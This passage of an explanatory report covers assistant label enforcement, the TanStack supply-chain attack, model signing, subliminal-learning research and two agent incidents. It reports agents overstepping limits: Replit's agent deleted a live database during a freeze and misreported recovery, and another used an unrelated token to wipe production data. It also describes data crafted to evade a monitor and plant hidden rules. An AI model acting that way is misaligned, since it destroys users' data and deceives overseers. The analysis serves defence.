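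The differences are larger still between companies. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reports tests from May 2026 in which four assistants received the same request to summarise a file stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service. The other three assistants used connectors, which fetch files on the user's behalf:

| File | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
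| User has no permission to open it | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Label, with a DLP rule against Copilot | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Label with encryption, same DLP rule | Blocked | Couldn't decrypt it | Couldn't decrypt it | Showed a decrypted preview |

Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has an interest in this comparison. The test was also somewhat unfair, because the DLP rule applied only to Copilot and not to the other companies' products. Still, a manager who labelled the file "Confidential" would probably not expect its protection to depend on which assistant an employee used.

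As the first row shows, permissions were more reliable because SharePoint checks them itself before it returns a file, so every assistant is subject to the same check. Copilot's own software applies the DLP rule, which has no effect on a program that doesn't check for it.

Encryption relies less on software following the label, because a program without the key can't read the text. But once a user has opened the file, the protection again depends on the software. In another test, the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins summarised an encrypted file open in Excel, although its label forbade copying.

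### Catching an ignored label

Users got no warning of the February error, because a summary of a confidential email looks like any other summary. A writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, who covers these controls professionally, learned of the problem from a reader's comment after the fix had arrived.

A company could have detected the error with test messages:

1. Put a message with an invented fact in each folder, such as a budget of $48,213 for a project that doesn't exist, and label it "Confidential".
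2. Put a second message with a different invented fact in the same folder, without a label.
3. Ask Copilot for both facts in every application that employees use.
4. Alert an administrator if an answer contains the labelled fact, or if it lacks the unlabelled one.
5. Repeat the test every day.

The unlabelled message is necessary because Copilot might otherwise pass the test by failing to search the folder. Bertram recommends a similar comparison, asking the same question before and after an administrator turns on the rule. The daily repetition matters because Microsoft can change Copilot's code without the customer doing anything.

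The test has to cover many combinations of folder, label and application. A company that tested only the inbox would have missed this error, and even five folders, four labels and six applications require 120 pairs of questions. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* advises customers to test labels in the applications their users rely on. But Microsoft is better placed to run the full set, since it knows when its code changes and can test before customers receive the update.

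According to Microsoft's documentation, a changed DLP policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond (2026) found that some newer policies took much longer. A failed test on the first day may only mean that the rule hasn't arrived yet, but the confidential files are unprotected until it does.

Microsoft's audit logs record which stored files Copilot accessed in each conversation, along with their labels, so an administrator could also notice failures by searching the logs for files that a rule should have excluded. The logs can be incomplete, though. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes an earlier flaw that let users work with sensitive files through Copilot without leaving an audit record. Microsoft fixed the flaw without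 notifying customers.

A better design would pass all content through one check just before Copilot's model receives it, which would require fewer tests. The check would read a message's label whether the message came from the inbox or from Sent Items. Similarly, Meta's Policy Zones sends data flows in its warehouse to a central service, and FIDES checks labels before each tool call. Microsoft hasn't explained its code error in enough detail to establish whether a single check would have prevented it.

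In July 2026, Microsoft introduced a single notice to tell users when a DLP policy has restricted content. It covers all the Copilot features that share its chat software, including those in Teams and Outlook on the web. That software would be a natural place for a single DLP check, though the shared notice doesn't prove that one exists. An error in a shared check could expose every folder in every application at once, but it would also be far easier to find, because almost any test message would reveal it.

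A check inside Copilot wouldn't cover ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Microsoft recommends that other companies' tools respect its customers' labels. But Microsoft runs the service that provides the files to these tools, so it could in principle refuse their requests for labeled files, as it already does when the user lacks permission.

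## The TanStack attack and malicious packages with valid provenance

Malware can carry a correct record of origin that passes every check. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages from TanStack, a family of free libraries for building websites. Each version came with a valid signed statement that correctly identified TanStack's own build process as its source.

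TanStack distributes its packages through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Someone who installs a package gets a bundle that a build process assembled from the maintainers' source code. The source is usually public, but reading it doesn't help much if the bundle contains something else. Build provenance links each bundle to the source and build process that produced it.

### What a signed build record states

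The attestations on npm follow a format from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open project that sets standards for protecting software against tampering. An attestation includes a hash of the package, so it fits only that exact file. For the TanStack packages, it also named:

- the builder, a machine hosted by GitHub, where TanStack keeps its code;
- the source repository, TanStack/router;
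- the workflow, a file called release.yml that lists the steps of a release.

The signature comes from a free public service. As Sigstore describes it, signing works as follows:

1. The signing software creates a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking signatures.
2. It sends the public key to Sigstore with an identity token, which states which workflow is running.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to that workflow.
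4. The software signs the package and throws the private key away.
5. Sigstore enters the package's hash, the signature and the certificate in a public log that accepts additions but no changes.

Developers therefore have no long-term signing key that could be stolen. But Sigstore certifies only which workflow requested the signature and doesn't check what that workflow was doing.

A user's software can later check that the signature matches the package, that Sigstore issued the certificate, that the log contains the entry, and that the certificate names the expected workflow. The last check requires someone to decide which workflow to expect. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, a green check mark on a package's page leads to the build run, the source version, the workflow file and the log entry. A single command checks the signatures on every package a developer has installed.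 GitHub's *Artifact attestations* warns that attestations bring no security benefit unless somebody verifies them.

These checks work well against an attacker who steals a maintainer's password and uploads a package from a laptop. Something close to this happened to Mistral, a French AI company, during the same wave of attacks. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), a security advisory, states that version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python package had no matching source version or release run, and that the upload bypassed the company's normal release process. An installer that required a record of a build in Mistral's repository would have rejected this version.

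How much a record is worth depends on who could have interfered with it. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build process made the package | Honest mistakes, since the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service makes and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing identity out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

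Level 2 ensures that the record comes from the build service, but anyone who can influence the build can still influence the package. Level 3 requires the build service to prevent one build from affecting another, even within the same project.

### Six minutes in May

The TanStack attackers got their code to run inside the project's legitimate build. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, reports that two malicious versions of each affected package were released between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The attestations named the correct builder, repository and workflow because the packages did come from them.

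Installing one of these versions ran the malware in it, which collected passwords and access keys from the developer's machine. The malware then tried to publish infected versions of any packages the developer maintained. The campaign spread this way to more than 170 packages. They included packages from Mistral and from UiPath, which sells automation software and AI agents, as well as guardrails-ai, a library for checking the output of language models.

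Agent permissions didn't stop the attack either. TanStack had authorised its release workflow to publish packages, so npm accepted the malicious ones. On the victims' machines, the malware used the developers' legitimate access, much as Harry's text editor did in Sandhu's example.

Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack had no internal alert and learned of the attack from them, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The project later acknowledged that the malware could have gone unnoticed for far longer if it hadn't accidentally broken some of TanStack's tests.

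The damage at the two best-known AI companies seems to have been limited. Mistral (2026) traced its case to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. Its malicious npm packages couldn't run because a file was missing, but the Python package worked on Linux and was available for about three hours.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data or altered its software. But the affected repositories held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced the certificates and asked everyone with its macOS apps to update by 12 June. Someone with a stolen certificate could have put a genuine OpenAI signature on a fake ChatGPT app,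 though OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so.

### Had the attackers defeated level 3?

On the day of the attack, *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reported that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, had discovered the attack, and several other reports made the same claim. If the claim were right, level 3 would have failed at its main job, preventing tampering during the build.

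SLSA, the project behind the standard, accepted that the signatures were valid but replied that a level describes the build service and can't be determined from a signature. The provenance built into npm meets level 2, which doesn't require isolation. A service that met level 3 would have blocked the attackers' route.

The documents support SLSA on this point, though it has an interest in defending its standard. According to GitHub's documentation, its attestations by themselves provide level 2, and projects need a further arrangement to reach level 3. The attestation that Kurmi reproduces lists the builder, the repository and the workflow, but no level.

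That omission makes the mistake understandable. A developer who saw a green check mark in May would have needed to know the rules for GitHub's build machines to tell which level it stood for. The correction also didn't help anyone who had already installed the packages, because TanStack hadn't offered a level 3 version.

Both sides agree on the more important limit, that accurate provenance doesn't show a package is safe. Kurmi writes that provenance confirms which build process produced a package, but not whether that process behaved as intended. SLSA goes further and says that even level 3 doesn't ensure that the source code was written with good intentions. If a TanStack maintainer had written the malware into the source and released it normally, a level 3 provenance record would have been entirely accurate.

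To reach level 3 on GitHub, developers also have to run their builds through a shared workflow that they don't write themselves. This means trusting whoever controls the workflow, who could compromise every project that uses it. This is probably still an improvement, because one workflow is easier to guard than hundreds.

Level 2 is still useful against impostors, because an attacker who publishes a package with a name like TanStack's can't produce a record that points to TanStack's repository. *Build Provenance for All Package Registries*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says the record guarantees that the links to the source are real, but users still have to follow those links and decide whether to trust what they find.

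### Reviewing the source, repeating the build, watching the release

Version 1.2 of the standard, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, also covers source code. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels. The first requires a version control system, the second a permanent history with signed records of who changed what, and the third continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules. The fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch (a line of development such as the one used for releases).

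These records wouldn't have exposed the TanStack packages, because the attackers' code entered during the build and the attestations named a source version that the maintainers had legitimately approved. The records would have been more useful three weeks later, when attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"*, the attackers released 96 malicious versions of 32 packages, all with valid npm provenance. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* quotes the security company Wiz as saying that the malicious changes bypassed code review. If users' software had required evidence that two people had approved the source, it would have found none.

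A reviewer can still approve a malicious change that looks harmless. The standard also lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from the two-person rule if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. This condition doesn't cover the text that the robot reads, so a coding agent could arguably qualify even though a prompt injection in a bug report could change what it writes. An organisation that exempts its coding agents loses most of the benefit of the fourth level.

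Independent rebuilds would have caught the TanStack attack. In an independent rebuild, a second organisation builds the package on its own machines from the source version named in the attestation, then compares the result with the published package. Kurmi compared clean and malicious versions of one TanStack package and found that the malicious one had 124 files instead of 101 and was 3.7 times as large. A rebuild from the approved source would have lacked the extra files.

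An exact comparison works only if the same source always produces the same package, but many builds include details that change, such as the current time. If the results differ for harmless reasons, users can install the rebuilder's copy, but then they have to trust the rebuilder. Rebuilding also can't help when the malware is in the source, because the rebuilder would reproduce it.

Someone could also have compared the size and contents of the new packages with those of earlier versions. Like a data contract, this check would not depend on where the packages came from. It would sometimes delay a legitimate release that had grown a lot.

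Monitoring could have revealed the attack even sooner than a rebuild. Both of the build runs that published malicious packages failed because a test step detected a problem, and a failed run shouldn't publish anything. SLSA estimates that an alert on packages from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes, but standard provenance verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. This alert would have depended on a mistake by the attackers, though, since malware that left the tests intact would have come from a run marked as successful.

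Few organisations can perform all these checks on the thousands of packages they may depend on. SLSA therefore lets a trusted verifier examine the records once and publish its verdict in a signed summary that others can check. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake by the verifier spreads to everyone who relies on the summary.

Two simpler measures don't need a record of origin. OpenAI was introducing a setting that makes its developers' machines refuse very new packages. It says its new configurations would have prevented the download, but the two affected devices didn't have them yet. Since outsiders found the malware within 20 minutes, even a one-day delay would probably have been enough. But a delay helps only if someone else examines new packages in the meantime, and it also holds back urgent security fixes.

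The other measure is human approval. On 22 May, GitHub, which runs npm, announced in *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) that projects could place new versions in a queue, where nobody can install them until a maintainer passes a two-factor check and approves them. By September, automated releases could use the queue by default but needed a separate setting to publish directly, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). npm had also begun to scan packages for malware at publication.

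This approval step limits what the release workflow may do, so it is an agent permission rather than a rule on data. It would have given TanStack's maintainers a chance to stop all 84 versions. They might still have missed the attack, because it coincided with a legitimate change to the source and a new release wouldn't have looked out of place. A maintainer approving 42 packages in a row is also unlikely to inspect each one.

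### Signatures on models and media

Developers can sign AI models with the same tools. A model usually consists of several large files that hold its settings and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool, which it developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool lists a hash of every file and signs the list, either through Sigstore or with an organisation's own key. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue that year. Both signing a model and checking its signature are voluntary.

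Suppose a hospital downloads a signed model for summarising patients' records. A valid signature shows that the files are exactly the ones the publisher signed. The signature check will fail if someone has replaced a weight file on the download site or uploaded a fake under the publisher's name. The hospital should run this check before loading the model, because some file formats can execute code as they load.

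The signature no longer applies once anyone changes the files. If a volunteer compresses the model to fit on a smaller computer, every hash of the weights changes. The volunteer can sign the new version, but that signature covers only the new files. To connect them to the original, the volunteer would also have to publish a record of the conversion, and the hospital would have to trust that record or repeat the conversion.

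Pictures and videos can lose their records unintentionally. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry group C2PA, attaches a signed history to a media file, including which camera or program made it. Platforms often remove such metadata when they process an upload. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post posted an AI-generated video with Content Credentials on eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. Viewers can't tell whether a platform deleted the record or ignored it, so a missing record doesn't show whether a video is real or fake. C2PA also supports invisible watermarks that software can use to find a lost record, but a platform still has to look for the watermark and display the result.

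A valid signature on a model doesn't show how the model behaves. If an attacker's code ran inside the training process, as it did inside TanStack's build, the publisher could unknowingly sign the altered model. The hospital would then have a validly signed model from the real publisher that might, for example, leave a particular drug out of its summaries.

The remedies for software are harder to apply to models. Retraining a large model can cost as much as training it the first time, and two runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights, so a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering. Reviewers also can't read billions of weights the way they read a change to source code, so they wouldn't see that one drug is missing. The publisher can at least sign a record of the training code, the datasets and any earlier model it started from. That would let the hospital find out whether its model came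 from a source later found to be compromised. The record wouldn't help if the training data looked harmless to everyone who inspected them, a problem covered in the section on subliminal learning.

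## Subliminal learning and training data whose harm cannot be seen

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can acquire a trait from training data that contain no visible trace of it. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists began to name the owl as its favourite animal. Nobody could have predicted this by reading the lists, but a record of which model wrote them, and under what instructions, would have shown the connection to owls. This is the strongest argument for recording the origin of training data.

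### Owls in lists of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which most later studies follow:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction) that it loves a certain animal.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
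4. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, which means that they train an existing model further. The student starts as a copy of the teacher's model and never receives the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' student models chose the owl 48 percentage points more often than the model did without this training. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher to be misaligned, so that it gave harmful answers on many subjects. Its students became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

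Several controls narrow down the cause. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt didn't acquire the preference, so training on numbers alone doesn't produce it. Shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers sharply reduced the effect, which suggests that their order matters. The preference also did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, another developer's model. Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student need to be built from the same base model.

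### Why a shared base model matters

They also gave a mathematical reason for this condition. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the model's output on a prompt x responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output on x now differs from the student's by about J(x)d. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

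s = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) d,

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s = η ‖J(x)d‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so to a first approximation, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. Training on lists of numbers moves the student toward the teacher as long as the teacher's change affects how it continues them. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix J, so the expression is no longer a square and the overlap can be positive or negative.

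The argument covers one small step and doesn't predict how much of a trait the student will acquire. It also doesn't quite fit the owl experiment, in which the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. A proposal by Blank and colleagues, cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), would fill this gap. They propose that a system prompt acts roughly like a fixed push on the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce that push.

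### Different base models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested whether a shared base model is really necessary. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models whose developers published versions that differ in their starting weights or training data. The next table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and by how much the preference typically rose in those cases:

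| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

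Even the lowest of these shares is well above chance. A shared base model therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Transfer between different base models matters more when the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word, a common way to train a small model from a larger one. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of them, the unrelated teacher had more influence than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

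Tang and colleagues also got a different result when they tested whether the order of the numbers matters. They replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but 5% to 36% in OLMo, so what carries the trait may depend on the model.

### A fragile effect with a wide reach

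Many attempts to reproduce subliminal learning fail. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the version with a system prompt clearly worked in only one of four models and failed to transfer a more complex opinion, "AI is superior to humans".

The effect can also disappear when the system prompt or training method changes. Nief and colleagues trained a student with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the same prompt was present and in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. They found no effect when they updated all of the student's weights, and concluded that the phenomenon was an artifact of LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on.

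Feng and colleagues dispute that conclusion. After choosing a suitable learning rate for each setup, they found that the smallest add-on had the strongest effect. A student with this add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. The second kind of student also showed the effect when trained on far more data. In these experiments, limiting how much a model could change made the transfer stronger, which is bad news for developers who hoped such limits would protect it.

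The traits go well beyond favourite animals. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, report three examples in which teacher and student shared a base model:

- **A skill:** A student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved its own letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy.
- **A hidden rule:** A teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names.
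- **Cheating:** A student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

The students remained weaker than their teachers, and some experiments needed the teacher's probabilities or an unusually large number of lists. But a failed attempt at transfer gives a developer little assurance, since transfer might succeed with a different prompt, training method or amount of data.

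### Data that pass inspection

Reading the training data more carefully may not prevent subliminal learning. Gisler and colleagues tested this by having teachers paraphrase sentences instead of writing numbers. A language model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a second model rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had approved. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher still chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was 18 points. The results were similar for eagles, but the effect was small for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls.

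Inspection can sometimes reveal a preference hidden in training data. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, teacher models answer ordinary questions, and filters remove every answer that mentions the teacher's favourite subject. Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often still identify the preference in the remaining answers. That may explain why phantom transfer also works between unrelated models, since any model can learn from a hint in the text.

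Developers could also try using data attribution to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's unwanted behaviour, then removing the examples that contributed most. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) answers "Not Reliably" in its full title.

People may also design data to get past inspection. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against a monitor similar to one that Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The contest was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, but the experiment shows that data can pass a realistic screen and misalign a model.

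An inspector who checks each dataset separately may also approve two datasets that are harmful when mixed. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Some poisoned data had almost no effect alone but created a hidden behaviour once the researchers added clean data. In one experiment, the share of misaligned answers under a particular instruction rose from 7% to 16%, while answers under an ordinary instruction stayed about as safe as before. The researchers mainly used two small language models, so the effect may differ in large ones.

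### What a record of origin needs

A provenance record identifies the model that produced the data, so testers can examine that model directly instead of trying to find harm in the data. For example, they can easily detect a teacher model's preference for owls by prompting it with questions about animals. Gisler and colleagues suggest that this approach may still work where filtering fails, although they didn't test it.

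The record has to contain more than the teacher model's name and version. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 nano wrote both the dolphin lover's paraphrases and the neutral ones. Only the system prompt differed, so a record of the model and version would have been identical for both.

A model can influence another model's training without writing any of the data. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive, which often come from a second model acting as judge. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that a judge's trait can pass to the model being trained through the scores alone.

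The effect can occur even without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal by selecting which numbers from an ordinary random number generator it learned from. A record that gave the source as "random number generator" would have been true but would have omitted the selection that caused the change.

These results suggest the following fields:

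| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and its base model | Transfer is usually strongest within one base model |
| System prompt and other steering | The trait may exist only in the instructions |
| The model's training history | Similar teachers can pass on different amounts of a trait |
| Source of the prompts | A trait may appear only when later prompts resemble those used in training |
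| Filters and other selection | Selection alone can carry a trait |
| Models that scored the data | Scores can carry a trait |
| Form of the training signal | Probabilities can carry more than text |

Another result from Tang and colleagues shows why the training history belongs on the list. They used two sets of documents to train teacher models to prefer bears, one stating the preference at the beginning and the other at the end. Both groups of teachers showed about the same preference, but those trained on the first set passed on much less of it. Testing the teachers' behaviour would not have revealed this difference.

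The record should stay outside the text that the student reads. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising tags that identify the generating model before mixing data from several sources, because the student could learn to associate a trait with the tag. They haven't tested this remedy, but it would take little effort.

### A rule for the training pipeline

Suppose a company trains its new assistant partly on 50,000 arithmetic exercises that an older model wrote in January. In March, testers discover that the older model cheats on programming tasks. The exercises are correct and don't mention programming, so no content filter would remove them. With complete records, the company could apply a rule before each training run:

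1. The service that runs the older model writes the record automatically as the model produces the exercises.
2. Before training, software collects the records of every dataset in the planned mixture.
3. It stops the run if a record is incomplete or if any model in the records has failed its tests.
4. If a source shares a base model with the new assistant, testers train a trial copy on the whole mixture and another without that source's data, then compare their behaviour.
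5. The finished assistant inherits the combined record, much as models at Meta inherit the labels of their training tables.

To write the rule more exactly, let S(D) be the set of all sources behind a dataset D. A source is a model together with its instructions, whether it wrote, selected or scored the data, and the set also includes the sources from which those models learned. If F is the set of sources that have failed their tests, the company may train on D only if

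S(D) ∩ F = ∅.

For a mixture of two datasets, the sources combine:

S(D₁ ∪ D₂) = S(D₁) ∪ S(D₂).

This is Denning's rule applied to sources instead of confidentiality categories. It makes the January exercises unusable as soon as the older model is added to F in March, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the exercises.

The rule also brings back label creep. Developers routinely use one model to write, filter or score the training data for the next, so a single failure could block every later model and everything those models wrote. The company would need a way to clear data for use, as Meta does with reclassification, and the trial copies in the fourth step could provide evidence. That evidence would be imperfect, because a student that behaves well under one system prompt may show the trait under another. Testers would have to try the prompts used in training as well as ordinary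 ones.

A looser rule could exclude a failed source only when it shares a base model with the student. This would block much less data and prevent the strongest transfers, but the experiments with Pythia and OLMo show that some weaker transfers would still occur. That is probably acceptable if the trait is a taste for owls. If the source model is known to cheat or deceive, the company should exclude its data whatever the student's base model, because replacing 50,000 arithmetic exercises is cheap.

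### Records in practice

Dataset records have often lacked much simpler information than this. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used collections. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. A licence is usually a line of text that the creator has already written somewhere, so system prompts from old generation runs are likely to be missing or wrong even more often.

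The initiative's follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. The record of these restrictions was lost as people built new datasets from old ones, a loss that carrying labels forward is meant to prevent. These audits describe public datasets up to 2024. A laboratory that generates its own data could keep far better records, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

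The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content* records that the requirement took effect on 2 August 2025. Models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

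The form asks for the types and overall size of the training data, and for the main sources in each of several groups:

- public datasets, with the large ones listed by name;
- data licensed or obtained from other companies;
- material collected from websites, including a list of the most heavily used domains;
- data from the developer's own users;
- synthetic data, meaning data generated by AI.

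Developers have to name the general-purpose models they used to generate synthetic data if those models are on the market, but a general description is enough for their own unreleased models. A regulator could therefore learn that a company trained its assistant on the output of a particular commercial model, which is useful if that model later turns out to have a serious flaw.

But the summary covers a whole model rather than each batch of data. It doesn't have to include the teacher's system prompt, so the teacher prompted to love owls and the otherwise identical neutral teacher would produce the same entry. Developers publish the summary when they release a model, after training is over. The European Commission designed it to inform the public, including copyright holders, and it doesn't require any checks in the training pipeline.

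### True records and unknown traits

Even a careful developer can't record an origin it doesn't know. When software collects a web page, it can save the address and the date, but the page may not show that a language model wrote the text, let alone which one. The record would then correctly identify the website but omit the teacher model that wrote the text.

Web text comes from many authors, which may weaken any one model's influence. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the transfer nearly vanished when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. But their own results show that dilution isn't always safe, and nobody has established which outcome is more likely when a large model trains on billions of web pages.

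Data from a known and honest source can also have unwanted effects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. Clarke and colleagues produced a similar effect in smaller models by combining the old names with names from the same book that are still current. An investigator could use a provenance record to trace the odd behaviour to the book afterwards, but no sensible rule would have excluded the book in advance.

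The hardest case is a teacher whose trait nobody has discovered. Testers who never used a woman's name in a prompt would have found nothing unusual about the model that sometimes answered in French. Its record would have shown that it passed its tests, so the rule would have allowed its lists of numbers into training. A signed attestation would have confirmed only which tests it passed.

Provenance records are still useful once someone discovers the trait. The developer can search them for every dataset the teacher wrote, selected or scored, and for every model trained on those datasets. It can then test those models with women's names and withdraw or retrain the ones that answer in French. Without the records, the developer would have to test every model it has, including those that never learned from the faulty teacher.

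## Replit's deleted database and the failures that agent permissions stop

An AI agent can do serious damage without leaking anything or following instructions from an untrusted source. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose service builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a user's live database after the user had told it to change nothing. An ordinary limit on the agent's access would have prevented the deletion, which confidentiality and integrity labels would probably have allowed.

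### A freeze that existed only in the chat

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent about nine days building an app with Replit's agent and posted about it as he went. Gil, in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, reports that by the fourth day the agent had produced fake reports, invented people and begun to overwrite the database with fake entries. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) adds that Lemkin described a set of 4,000 records about fictional people.

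Lemkin then declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should not change the system. During the freeze, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies, according to SaaStr. The agent also told him that he couldn't recover the records because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin restored the data with Replit's rollback feature.

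The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. That may be what triggered the deletion, but a model's account of its own motives is generated text, and this model had just been wrong about the backups. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the more important point, that an agent working "in development deleted data from the production database", and called it unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). Programmers try out changes in development, while production holds the live data.

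Lemkin hadn't realised that the development and production versions of his app used the same database. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters telling the agent not to make changes, but none of them altered what the agent's credentials allowed. Seconds after Lemkin complained publicly that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service, the agent broke another freeze.

### Replit's separate databases

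Masad promised to separate the development and production databases automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but can only read a copy of the production database. An agent that repeated the July mistake in its normal workspace would destroy test data.

The agent's work can still affect live data when the user publishes a new version, because Replit then applies structural changes from development, such as a deleted column, to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for the user's approval. If the agent has renamed a column, the user must confirm the rename, or Replit drops the column's data. Without the permission, live data was in constant danger. The danger now depends on one decision by a person, although someone who can't program may find that decision hard.

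### A token in an unrelated file

Separate environments didn't save PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how a coding agent deleted his company's production database and its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. bubbles.town gives the sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a rehearsal copy of the system, when it found that some credentials didn't match.
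2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. It searched for a token, which is a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. The token had been made for adding and removing web domains.
4. Railway accepted the token for deleting a production volume and didn't ask for confirmation.
5. The volume also held its own backups, so they disappeared too.

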